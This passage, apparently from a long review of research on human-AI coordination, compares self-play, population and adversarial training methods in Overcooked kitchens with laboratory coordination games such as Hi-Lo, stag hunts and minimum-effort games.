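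Training on varied kitchens also seems to help agents cope with different conventions. In Counter Circuit, one ordinary self-play agent had learnt to go round clockwise and another anticlockwise, and they struggled when paired. An agent trained on many kitchens could work with either. Since it had practised near all the pots and onions, it could still do something useful when its partner took an unexpected route.

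The advantage shrinks when there are more conventions to choose from. Jha and colleagues also used a simple game in which two players must stand on different green squares. Their method scored 0.931, where a player who responds perfectly to either arrangement would score 0.955. When they added a second pair of rewarded squares, which raised the number of successful arrangements from two to four, their method scored 0.404, fictitious co-play 0.251 and ordinary self-play 0.083. The comparison may also somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because all the agents trained with an entropy bonus of 0.005, and Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play in Overcooked can keep improving up to a bonus of 0.50.

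Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Their own agents had trained on many kitchens but never these two, and still scored higher with people than fictitious co-play agents that had trained in them. E3T, which had also trained in them, scored higher still. Yet people rated the agents trained on many kitchens above E3T, and found them more adaptable and less frustrating. These agents also collided with people least often. They may have earned fewer points than E3T because they gave way to players whose plans were poor.

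Later work has extended both ideas. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) penalises agents for entering certain states, so that they practise other routes, and reports gains in the original kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied kitchens with varied partners.

### Kitchens where a wrong soup costs points

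Because wider experience helped so much in the original kitchens, Gessler and colleagues designed new ones where it wouldn't be enough. The new kitchens have several recipes, each cook sees only nearby squares, and only one cook can see which soup to make. The team loses 20 points for each wrong soup. Without this penalty, a cook could ignore its partner, alternate between two recipes, and get half the soups right.

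In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the informed cook can give up some reward to display the recipe. In the Test-Time kitchens, the informed cook can't display it, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. In Demo Cook, the informed cook has to show the recipe by putting the right ingredients in the pot. The last column of the table comes from Chirra and colleagues and the others from Gessler and colleagues.

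| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, other runs | Wider starting situations, other runs | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 203 |

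In four of the six kitchens, self-play agents with new partners scored lower on average than two cooks who stood still. A score of −81 means about four more wrong soups than right ones per game. Some pairs stopped working altogether, and others kept delivering the wrong soup. Training from a wider range of starting situations helped a lot in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, but most of the loss remained elsewhere. The agents had learnt arbitrary signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter, which supports the explanation that clashing conventions cause the loss.

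The programs in the last column did much better. Chirra and colleagues asked language models to write a cook's policy as computer code and improve it for up to two hours. They told the models to write a program that would work with programs from other runs, which the models had no access to. The models tested their programs in self-play, and Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its program with. Several of the programs signal a convention, detect when the partner departs from it and then try another.

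When Chirra and colleagues also instructed the models to maximise only the self-play score, which rewards doing well with an ideal partner, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with themselves but lost more with programs from other runs. The same models wrote more compatible programs when asked to. Some of that compatibility may come from the models' training data. Familiarity with these six kitchens is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of them but its programs still beat every earlier method in them.

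### What a simulated partner leaves out

A proxy human never learns from the game it is playing. If a self-play agent keeps taking the same route, the proxy may keep getting in its way, whereas a person can notice the pattern and step aside. This may be why Carroll and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect with real people. In this respect, simulations probably exaggerate the loss.

In other respects, these experiments may understate the loss. The proxies are built from recordings of a few games per kitchen, and the researchers had already excluded the worst players. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans* compared the movements of such proxies with those of the people they imitate and found that the proxies missed part of the human range. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) also cites the small dataset as a difficulty in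 comparing results. An agent that does well with the proxy may therefore still fail with a person whose style never appeared in the recordings.

The scoring also limits how large a loss the experiments can show. No pair can score below 0 in the original Overcooked, so the unbounded losses of the penalty game cannot occur there. The new kitchens deduct 20 points for each wrong soup, so scores can be negative, but the time available to deliver soups still limits the loss.

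If Gessler and colleagues had set that penalty at 200, a pair with clashing codes would have lost ten times as much for every wrong soup. The agents would have learned little about this risk in self-play, because once two cooks share a working code, they rarely deliver a wrong soup and so rarely incur the penalty, whatever its size.

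## Laboratory games between people: when it is right to expect a maximiser

Unlike a proxy human, a person can work out what the other player wants and probably expects. If two people share a reward and both know it, each may have enough reason to expect a maximiser. Economists and philosophers have examined this idea with a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose High or Low without talking. If both choose High, each receives 2. If both choose Low, each receives 1, and if they differ, neither receives anything. The two players always receive the same payoff, only one outcome is best, and reaching it takes no skill.

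The max-max choice is High. In their review of the theory, *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (2018), Gold and Colman report that virtually all players chose High in experiments by Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (*Explaining Focal Points*, 2010).

Explaining why they are right is harder. Each player does best by matching the partner's choice. If the partner chooses High with probability p, High is worth 2p and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better when p is above 1/3. But the partner's choice depends on the same calculation about the first player, and the game gives neither player a starting value for p. Best-response reasoning is therefore circular and does not single out High.

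Altruism doesn't remove the circularity in the players' reasoning. Any weighted average of two identical payoffs is the same payoff, so two altruists face the same game. Assuming that the partner is equally likely to choose High or Low doesn't help either. Under that assumption, High has an expected payoff of 1 and Low ½. But as Gold and Colman point out, if this argument for High were sound, the partner would follow it too and choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption.

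### "What should we do?"

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dealt with the problem by making payoff dominance, the preference for the best equilibrium, a rule of rational play. Rational players then choose High, but the rule assumes what needed explaining, and Harsanyi and Selten considered it a stopgap.

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a different answer, team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?" The player finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, then does their own part in it. Finding that combination requires no forecast of the partner, so the circular reasoning never starts. In a common-payoff game with a single best combination, a team reasoner chooses the max-max action.

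Gold and Colman argue that this choice is fully rational for a player who identifies with the group. But they doubt that rationality alone can require anyone to identify with a group, and suggest that any such obligation would be moral. So even the best argument for max-max depends on whether the partner identifies with the group.

Team reasoning and max-max can differ if several outcomes tie for best. Bardsley and colleagues asked people to pick one of four options labelled 10, 10, 10 and 9. Each option paid its labelled amount if both players picked it and nothing otherwise. The most common choice was the 9. This is Hu and colleagues' lever game with human players, and people found the answer that self-play agents miss. They may have reasoned that "pick the 9" was the best plan both players could carry out.

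Bacharach also considered players who can't be sure that the other is a team reasoner. Let ω be the probability that any given player is one, and suppose that everybody else chooses Low. If team reasoners choose High, the pair receives 2 when both are team reasoners, 1 when neither is and 0 when only one is. The average is

`2ω² + (1 − ω)²`

If team reasoners choose Low, the pair always receives 1. High is the better plan only when its expected payoff is more than 1, which requires ω to be above 2/3. If a mismatch cost both players 10, ω would have to be above 22/23, or about 96 per cent. Bacharach's team reasoner is a max-max player when ω is 1, but otherwise takes the penalty for a mismatch into account.

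In Sugden's stricter version, players reason as a team only if they have some assurance that the others will too, for example from an existing convention. In his later work, a convention only has to give everyone more than they could guarantee themselves alone, so even a convention of choosing Low can qualify in Hi-Lo.

### When a mismatch costs money

People may succeed in Hi-Lo without reasoning as a team. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, some players choose without thinking, others respond to those players, and so on. If the unthinking players choose at random, this theory also predicts High. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) used a common-payoff game in which the two explanations predict different choices. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount, and if not, both lose the larger number.

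The max-max choice is 10. With a partner who picks at random, choosing 10 loses 8 units on average, whereas choosing 2 or 3 loses 5.2. At the University of Amsterdam, 44 people played for real money, starting with 30 units worth €15. With a human partner, 28 of them (64 per cent) chose 10. When a computer drew the partner's number at random, only 6 did. Most of those who chose 10 with a human partner evidently expected that person to choose it too.

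The players who chose 10 were right to do so. With a partner drawn from these players, choosing 10 gained about 2.7 units on average, and any other number lost at least 3. Still, more than a third of the players didn't choose 10, so choosing it carried a large risk of the worst outcome in the game. Choosing a more cautious number didn't rule out that outcome, because every number loses 10 if the partner makes the wrong choice.

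Bardsley and Ule then made the best number harder to find. In one version, prime numbers paid their full value and other numbers paid half, which made 7 the best. In the hardest, players had to solve 9ˣ = 59,049 to find that it was 5. In each of three such versions, about half the players chose the best number. A player who chose it would have lost up to about 1.4 units on average, because so many partners missed it, but would have lost more with any other number.

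The same people also played with a computer that was certain to pick the best number. Only 57, 43 and 47 per cent matched it in the three versions, so many hadn't worked out the answer. Of those who matched the computer, 83 per cent had chosen the same number with a person. In these games, then, failing to work out the best number was a bigger obstacle than doubting that the partner would choose it. Players tended to choose somewhat lower numbers with a person than with the computer, which suggests that a few were allowing for the other person's mistakes.

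### A stag hunt is not a common-payoff game

Much of the laboratory evidence on caution comes from stag hunts, named after an example of Rousseau's. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann, each receives 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If they split up, the cautious one, who hunts hare, receives 8 and the one hunting stag receives 0. Their interests are aligned, since both like the stag outcome best, but their payoffs differ when they split up.

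Payoff dominance selects stag. In a game like this one, Harsanyi and Selten's rival principle, risk dominance, selects the action that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Against that partner, stag is worth 4.5 and hare 7.5, so hare is risk dominant. If the partner hunts hare with probability q, stag is worth 9(1 − q) and hare is worth 8(1 − q) + 7q. Stag is better only if q is below 1/8, the critical error rate for this game.

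Now suppose the hunters split everything they catch and a mismatch leaves both with 0. This is Hi-Lo with payoffs of 9 and 7. Stag is better when 9(1 − q) > 7q, that is, when q is below 9/16. The best outcome still gives each player 9, but a player who hunts hare alone no longer gets 8, so stag is now risk dominant as well as payoff dominant. Risk dominance and payoff dominance always agree in a symmetric game with two players, two actions and identical payoffs, because a mismatch leaves the bold and the cautious player with the same payoff.

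The difference also affects whether promises help. Aumann observed that a hunter wants the other to hunt stag even when planning to hunt hare, since a hare hunter gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 otherwise. The other hunter therefore can't infer the speaker's plans from a promise to hunt stag. Harsanyi gave up payoff dominance because of this argument. It doesn't apply to Hi-Lo, where a player who means to choose Low wants the partner to choose Low too and has no reason to promise High. After even a brief conversation, it should therefore be much safer to expect a maximiser in a common-payoff game than in a stag hunt.

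### How the penalty and experience change people's choices

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) measured how people respond to the stakes in stag hunts. In the main experiment, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts side by side in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Both players received 90 points if they both hunted stag and 60 if they both hunted hare. The payoffs for a mismatch varied between games. At the end, the students were paid for one randomly chosen game, at $35 per 100 points.

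The table shows the four games in which hunting hare alone earned 45 points. The critical error rate is the largest share of hare hunters at which hunting stag still earns at least as many points on average as hunting hare.

| Points for hunting stag alone | Critical error rate | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 30 | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| 20 | 53% | 59% | 40% |
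| 10 | 47% | 43% | 19% |

The best joint outcome is the same in all four games, so a max-max player would hunt stag every time. The students were much less willing to hunt stag when the payoff for hunting it alone was lower, and the differences between the games grew with experience. When a lone stag hunter got 20 points, stag was risk dominant, and enough students chose it in round 1 to make it the better choice on average. They still abandoned it, and by round 15 hare was the better choice.

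A higher payoff for hunting hare alone had a similar effect. In two games it was 85 points, almost as much as the stag. When a lone stag hunter got 40 points, the critical rate was 20 per cent and the share choosing stag fell from 60 to 50 per cent. When a lone stag hunter got 10, the critical rate was 9 per cent and the share fell from 40 to 9 per cent. A general dislike of gambling doesn't seem to explain the caution. Dal Bó and colleagues repeated the experiment with points that served as chances of winning a fixed prize, a method meant to remove the effect of attitudes to risk, and got very similar results.

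Payoffs alone don't determine how often people choose stag. In one game where stag was risk dominant, more than 90 per cent of one group ended up choosing it, compared with less than 20 per cent of another. Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. Among the games with critical rates between 10 and 50 per cent, the share choosing stag in round 8 ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. People chose stag more often when they played a single game instead of 16 at once, even with the same payoffs. An error rate measured in one group can therefore be a poor predictor of another group's, especially if the setting has changed.

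### Larger groups

With more than two players, one cautious person can spoil the result for everybody. In the experiments of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, players each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives the payoff in dollars as

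`0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)`

If everyone chooses 7, each player receives $1.30. A player who chooses 7 receives only $0.10 if anyone else chooses 1, while a player who chooses 1 receives $0.70 whatever the others choose. As in the stag hunt, the payoffs are aligned but not identical.

Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents if any of them chooses 1. If everyone chooses either 1 or 7, then 7 is the better choice only when the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. In a pair, the partner must choose 7 more than half the time. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 must do so more than 95 per cent of the time, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. Choosing 7 in a large group may therefore be a mistake even when each member is fairly reliable.

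Groups of 14 to 16 students first played this game, then a version in which effort cost nothing, and then the original again. Finally, some of them played it in pairs.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Large group, costly effort | 72% reached the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Large group, free effort | 96% reached the highest effort by round 5 |
| Large group, costly effort again | 84% reached the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
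| Same partner every round, costly effort | 90% reached the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| New partner every round, costly effort | No clear trend |

The slide to the lowest effort wasn't due to confusion, since the same students chose the highest effort when it was free. With free effort, everyone in the group receives the same payoff, so this version is a true common-payoff game, and nearly all the players maximised. But it requires little trust, because choosing 7 never pays less than choosing a lower number, even if others shirk.

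When effort became costly again, the groups fell to the lowest effort faster than they had the first time, even though they had just succeeded together. Fixed pairs did better, partly because each player had fewer people to worry about and partly because a player could choose 7 for a few rounds to encourage the partner to follow. Players who changed partners couldn't do this, and their efforts drifted.

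Large groups don't always slide towards low effort. In a related experiment with groups of nine, each player's payoff depended on the group's median effort and on how close their own effort was to it, so a single low effort did little damage. Crawford reports that these groups converged on the first round's median. Myung and Romero, in *Designing Experiments with Computational Testbeds*, predicted from simulations that a higher cost of effort would make groups settle on a lower minimum, and then confirmed it with people.

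None of these experiments combined identical payoffs with a safe alternative and a heavy penalty. Bardsley and Ule's players shared a penalty that no choice could rule out, and the cautious players in the stag hunts and minimum-effort games were protecting only themselves. The results still allow a rough estimate of how large a penalty is worth risking. Suppose a bold action brings both players 10 if the partner cooperates and a penalty if not, while a cautious action always brings them 0. If 16 people in 44 failed to cooperate, as in Bardsley and Ule's first experiment, the bold action would have the higher average payoff only if the penalty were smaller than 17.5. The true limit may be lower, because some people who chose 10 when they had no safe option would presumably take one if it were available.

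## Experiments with people and trained agents as partners

In the laboratory games, both players were people looking at the same payoffs, so each could guess at the other's reasoning. A person playing with a trained agent has less basis for guessing and has to learn the agent's habits during the game. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test how well this works in Overcooked. Each person played in all five kitchens with only one type of agent, which had trained by self-play, by population-based training or with an imitation program (the "human-aware" agent).

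In three kitchens, people scored higher with the human-aware agent than with either of the other agents. In the other two kitchens, they scored about as high with it as with the better of the other agents. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, showed a significant effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person with a human-aware agent outscored two people playing together.

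The researchers excluded 41 games from these figures. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people deliberately got in the agent's way, apparently to find out what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games included, the human-aware agent's lead over population-based training was still significant, but its lead over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Excluding the games makes sense for measuring how well an agent helps someone who wants to make soup, but it also removes the people who behaved least like the partner a max-max agent expects.

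### Failures that people worked around

Carroll and colleagues describe several failures of the self-play agents. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots, and the agents had learnt to use only the top one, whereas people used both. An agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction during a given part of the task. If a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way.

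The human-aware agent was more flexible. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but it tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

Even so, the human-aware agent's lead was smaller than it had been with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learnt the agents' habits. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same path to the serving area, even when somebody was in the way. People worked this out and kept the corner clear. The human-aware agent benefited less, because people had less need to adapt to it and its own training partner had never adapted to anything.

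The comparison with the simulations is loose because the researchers improved the agents' training after the user study and reran only the simulations. But later evidence supports the explanation. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with 80 people, about half of whom described themselves as new to Overcooked. Scores rose as people played more games. They also point out that people can narrow the gap between good and bad agents by doing the work themselves.

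A self-play agent may get a respectable score with people because they end up playing the role its training partner played. The score measures the pair's joint performance, so it doesn't show which of them adapted.

### Partners with less skill

A self-play agent trains with a partner that is always as good as itself. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) instead trained an agent with partners of varying skill, a method they called fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one three times: before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. A new agent then learnt to do as well as possible with all 96. These partners followed a variety of conventions because they had different starting points, and varied in skill because they were saved at different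 stages of training.

The new agent did much better when its training partners varied in skill. The agent and a proxy human delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when the agent had trained with only fully trained partners. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Training only with experts, even experts with 32 different sets of habits, left the agent poorly prepared for a beginner.

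In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Averaged over the kitchens, people delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents from self-play, population training or training with an imitation program (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They also preferred it to each of the other three. The fictitious co-play agent divided its work almost equally between two pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

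Liang and colleagues got a very different result in their 2024 experiment. Their participants played one-minute games with nine agents in random order. The two kitchens were Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a version with both onions and tomatoes, in which a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table shows the average scores for five of the agents.

| The agent's training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
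|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | 26 | 34 |
| Program imitating people | 54 | 85 |
| Population trained to behave in varied ways | 76 | 64 |
| New partners generated from that population | 81 | 88 |
| New partners generated from that population and human games | 91 | 93 |

In this study, the agent trained on human data scored about twice as much as the fictitious co-play agent. Differences in training probably explain part of the reversal, because each study gave the losing method less data or fewer training partners than the other study did. Strouse and colleagues built their imitation programs from five recorded games per kitchen, while Liang and colleagues had several times as much data. For fictitious co-play, Liang and colleagues trained 8 self-play agents instead of 32. The ranking of the two methods therefore seems to depend on how much data and computing power each receives,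 and perhaps on the kitchen.

The last two rows come from a method called GAMMA, which also drops the assumption that a person will play like one of a fixed list of training partners. A neural network learns from recorded games to turn a short string of numbers, called a code, into a style of play. Codes between those of two known partners produce new partners with intermediate styles. GAMMA brought a clear gain in Multi-strategy Counter, from 64 to 88, but the rise from 76 to 81 in Counter Circuit was not significant. Adding human games gave the highest averages, although 93 was not significantly better than the 85 of the agent that trained with a simple imitation program.

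Some of the reported p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³, far too small for scores from 80 people. The analysis probably treated repeated measurements from the same person as independent. The largest differences in the table would most likely remain significant under a stricter test, but smaller ones might not.

### Partners who want a different soup

Every partner in a fictitious co-play population, skilled or not, is trained to maximise the official score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes how this causes problems when a person has other preferences. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but onion soup is the better choice because the tomatoes are further away. The partners in the population and the agent trained with them all learnt to make only onion soup. If a person started a tomato soup, the agent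 added onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

The paper's remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives some training partners a private reward, which is a randomly weighted sum of events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Each of these partners maximises its own reward, while the agent learns to maximise the official score with every partner. Half of the 36 partners had private rewards, and the other half maximised the official score.

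The researchers prove that any fixed partner policy, even one that looks like a string of mistakes, is part of a Nash equilibrium under some private reward. In principle, private rewards can therefore produce any partner whose policy is fixed, but the proof doesn't cover partners who learn during the game. In practice, the method also depends on the designer's list of events, because no choice of weights can represent a preference about something that isn't on the list.

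The new agent earned 278 points with a program that only put tomatoes in pots, while agents from three other methods earned between 16 and 23. Those three methods varied the partners' conventions or skill but assumed that every partner wanted the official score.

The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them into five groups, one for each kitchen. The volunteers first played however they liked and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then tried to score as many points as possible. During free play, they preferred the new agent by a clear margin.

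The results from the scoring games were more mixed. In Distant Tomato, the new agent put a wrong ingredient in a pot with tomatoes 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the other agents. It also correctly added tomatoes 1.41 times per game, which the others never did. With people who preferred onions, it earned 340 points, and the others earned 325 to 344. Preparing for people who preferred tomatoes therefore lost the agent few or no points with everyone else.

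In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, the new agent averaged 383 points with people, while the others averaged 317 to 324. Much of this gain seems to have come from using the middle pot, which the others mostly ignored. In two simpler kitchens with only onions, all the agents did about equally well. These averages are rough because each kitchen had only about 12 people, assuming the groups were equal in size.

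The advantage was much smaller with people than with the tomato program. A person who wants a high score can stop using tomatoes after seeing the agent spoil a soup or two, but the program keeps using them. The researchers acknowledge that people told to score highly may adapt to the agent, so they also examined how the pairs behaved, for example by counting wrong ingredients.

### Searching for the partners an agent handles badly

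An agent that trains with randomly chosen partners may spend most of its time with partners it can already handle, and meet too few difficult ones to reveal its weaknesses. GOAT, the method introduced in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025), instead searches for partners that the agent struggles with.

A search of this kind easily produces partners that sabotage the game. A partner rewarded for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with everyone else can learn a secret handshake, such as an unusual opening move. It then cooperates only if the other player gives the right reply, and otherwise sabotages the game. An agent that trains with such a partner learns nothing about playing with people.

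GOAT prevents this by starting from the same kind of partner generator as GAMMA, trained only on games between cooperating agents, and then freezing it. A second program, the adversary, chooses the code that the generator turns into a partner. The adversary can look for an awkward partner among those the generator already produces, but it can't train a new one to sabotage the game. It looks for the partner with the largest value of

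`partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the agent`

The difference between a partner's score with a copy of itself and its score with the agent estimates the agent's regret. If a partner scores 100 with its copy and 30 with the agent, the difference of 70 suggests that the agent has something to learn. As with minimax regret, the adversary gains nothing by choosing a partner who stands still. When Chaudhary and colleagues told the adversary only to minimise the score, it kept returning to unproductive partners, including one that stood in a corner, and the agent trained with it did worse.

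The estimate can also miss useful partners. A cook who only fetches onions scores 0 with a copy of itself, because neither serves a soup. A good agent could score highly with this cook by serving the soups, so an agent that fails to do so has a large true regret. Its estimated regret, however, is 0 or below. The self-play agent in *PopGen* did badly with specialists of this sort.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people, who each played six rounds with different agents in random order. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38 per cent higher than GAMMA, the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, the two did not differ significantly. They suggest that both methods were close to the best possible score there. A modest difference could also have gone undetected with only 40 participants.

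### New partners in new kitchens

Jha and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to work with people by practising in many kitchens, even if its only partner is a copy of itself. In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reported that such agents still develop their own habits. For instance, when the researchers put several of them in the same corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

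The new method therefore trains an agent with varied partners as well as in varied kitchens. The researchers first train six agents separately, each by self-play across many kitchens, and save versions from early, middle and late in their training. A new agent then trains with all these versions, again across many kitchens. It also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move.

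In a simple foraging game, two players score by standing on the same goal out of two. When the partner and the goal positions were both new, an agent trained only with itself earned about half as much as one trained with varied partners.

The researchers then recruited 73 people and assigned each to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents in random order. The new agent earned significantly more than the other five in t-tests on average scores, although it had never trained in either kitchen. Four of the others had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. People also found the new agent more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way. The comparison did not include GOAT or an ordinary self-play agent.

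One of the agent's choices closely resembles the choice in the tree game. In Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion beside a pot that contains one onion, and a pot further up contains two. Putting the onion in the nearer pot is quicker, but that soup then needs another onion from the partner. Walking to the upper pot takes longer but completes a soup at once. The agent usually chose the nearer pot when its partner was well trained, and more often walked to the upper pot when its partner was poorly trained.

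Whether the agent acted ambitiously or cautiously thus depended on how capable its partner seemed, broadly in line with the critical error rate. The researchers observed this with simulated partners. With people, they could read a rough estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, which loosely matched how much experience people said they had.

Other recent work suggests that human partners remain harder to work with than artificial ones. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 40 people played one-minute games with trained agents, and these pairs generally scored lower than pairs of agents. The researchers attribute the difference to people's varying experience with the game. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) introduces a harder task, in which people make burritos with GOAT, GAMMA or a new agent while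 seeing only the part of the kitchen around them.

### Mixed teams in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag

Before the Overcooked experiments, teams of people and self-play agents had performed well in two video games, Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, according to Carroll and colleagues. This appears to contradict the claim that agents trained with one another make poor partners for people.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the agents may have contributed individual skill instead of coordination. Both games are between teams, so an agent that outplays its opponents helps its side even if it pays little attention to its teammates. Suppose an agent could earn 100 points alone and a person 40, but they earn only 110 together. They would look like an excellent team compared with two people who earn 90, even though they lost 30 points by getting in each other's way.

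The reply is plausible, but it doesn't show that individual skill was the explanation. Strouse and colleagues describe a similar contrast, in which agents trained in a population could cooperate with people in competitive team games but not in games with only a shared reward. A direct test would compare the mixed team's score with the agent's score beside a teammate who does nothing. Forced Coordination comes close to such a test, because neither cook can deliver a soup alone.

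Solo scores would also help in interpreting the other kitchens. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person working alone in Counter Circuit could earn about 180 points in 1,200 time steps. At that rate, they would earn about 45 points in 300 steps, the length of a one-minute game in the study by Strouse and colleagues. If the games of Liang and colleagues ran at a similar speed, the 26 points that people earned with the fictitious co-play agent were fewer than a competent cook could have earned alone. Many of those participants were beginners, so the comparison is rough. Still, people may score lower with a bad partner than alone, and readers can't tell this from a ranking of agents without a solo score.

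### When only the person knows the goal

In these experiments, the agent learns the official reward before it meets any partner. In an assistance game, by contrast, a person and an agent share a reward that only the person knows, so the agent has to infer it from what the person does. Some researchers hope to build AI systems on this model, so that a system would pursue what its user wants instead of a goal fixed in advance.

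Rohin Shah, one of Carroll's co-authors, has argued that this approach will need agents that can coordinate with people. He says that learning what a person wants while learning to work with them is very hard for current training methods, so researchers divide the problem. Most study only the first half, where an agent infers preferences from examples or comparisons without having to act alongside anyone. But an agent that knows what a person wants can still be useless if it blocks their way or waits at the wrong pot. In Overcooked, the agent already knows the reward, so researchers can study coordination on its own.

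Shah was unsure whether assistance games are the right approach, and he expected them to leave some problems unsolved even if they were. He thought the study's main benefit would probably be to draw other researchers into work with human partners, so that they would find the problems sooner.

The tomato kitchen lies between the two cases. An agent trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play helps with tomato soup because a finished tomato soup scores more than a spoiled one. In an assistance game, the agent would treat the person's liking for tomatoes as part of the goal, and might fetch tomatoes even though onions were closer. It would then matter a great deal whether the agent assumed that people never make mistakes, because if it did, it would conclude that someone who picked up a tomato by accident wanted tomato soup.

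### Rare, large losses

People in these studies could learn the agents' habits because mistakes did little harm. A collision wastes a few seconds, and a spoiled soup wastes the time it took to make. Someone who has watched an agent stand idle at the top pot can start using that pot for the rest of the game. People would not have this chance to learn if the first misunderstanding broke something expensive or injured someone.

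The studies mostly report averages, which can conceal rare failures. Suppose an agent earns 20 points more per game than a cautious alternative, but loses 3,000 points to a misunderstanding in one game out of 100. On average, it scores about 10 points less per game. In a study where 73 people each play one game with it, the chance that the misunderstanding never occurs is 0.99⁷³, or about 48 per cent. In nearly half of such studies, the agent would therefore appear to be better.

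Even if all 73 games went well, the true failure rate could be as high as 4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The November 2026 study also drew each agent at random from eight separately trained versions, so people played only about nine games with each version. This design is sensible for comparing training methods, but it gives little information about a rare fault in a particular agent.

A larger study would help, but testing for failures directly may be more efficient. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* does this to compare three ways of making agents more robust. Its tests revealed effects that the average score generally didn't. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen with real people.

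Estimating that frequency is harder because people behave differently when the stakes change. The students in the stag hunts became more cautious when they stood to lose more from a mismatch, and a person working with an agent on a dangerous task might also take more care. That person might equally learn to trust the agent after many successful games and stop checking what it does. A one-minute cooking game would not reveal either effect.
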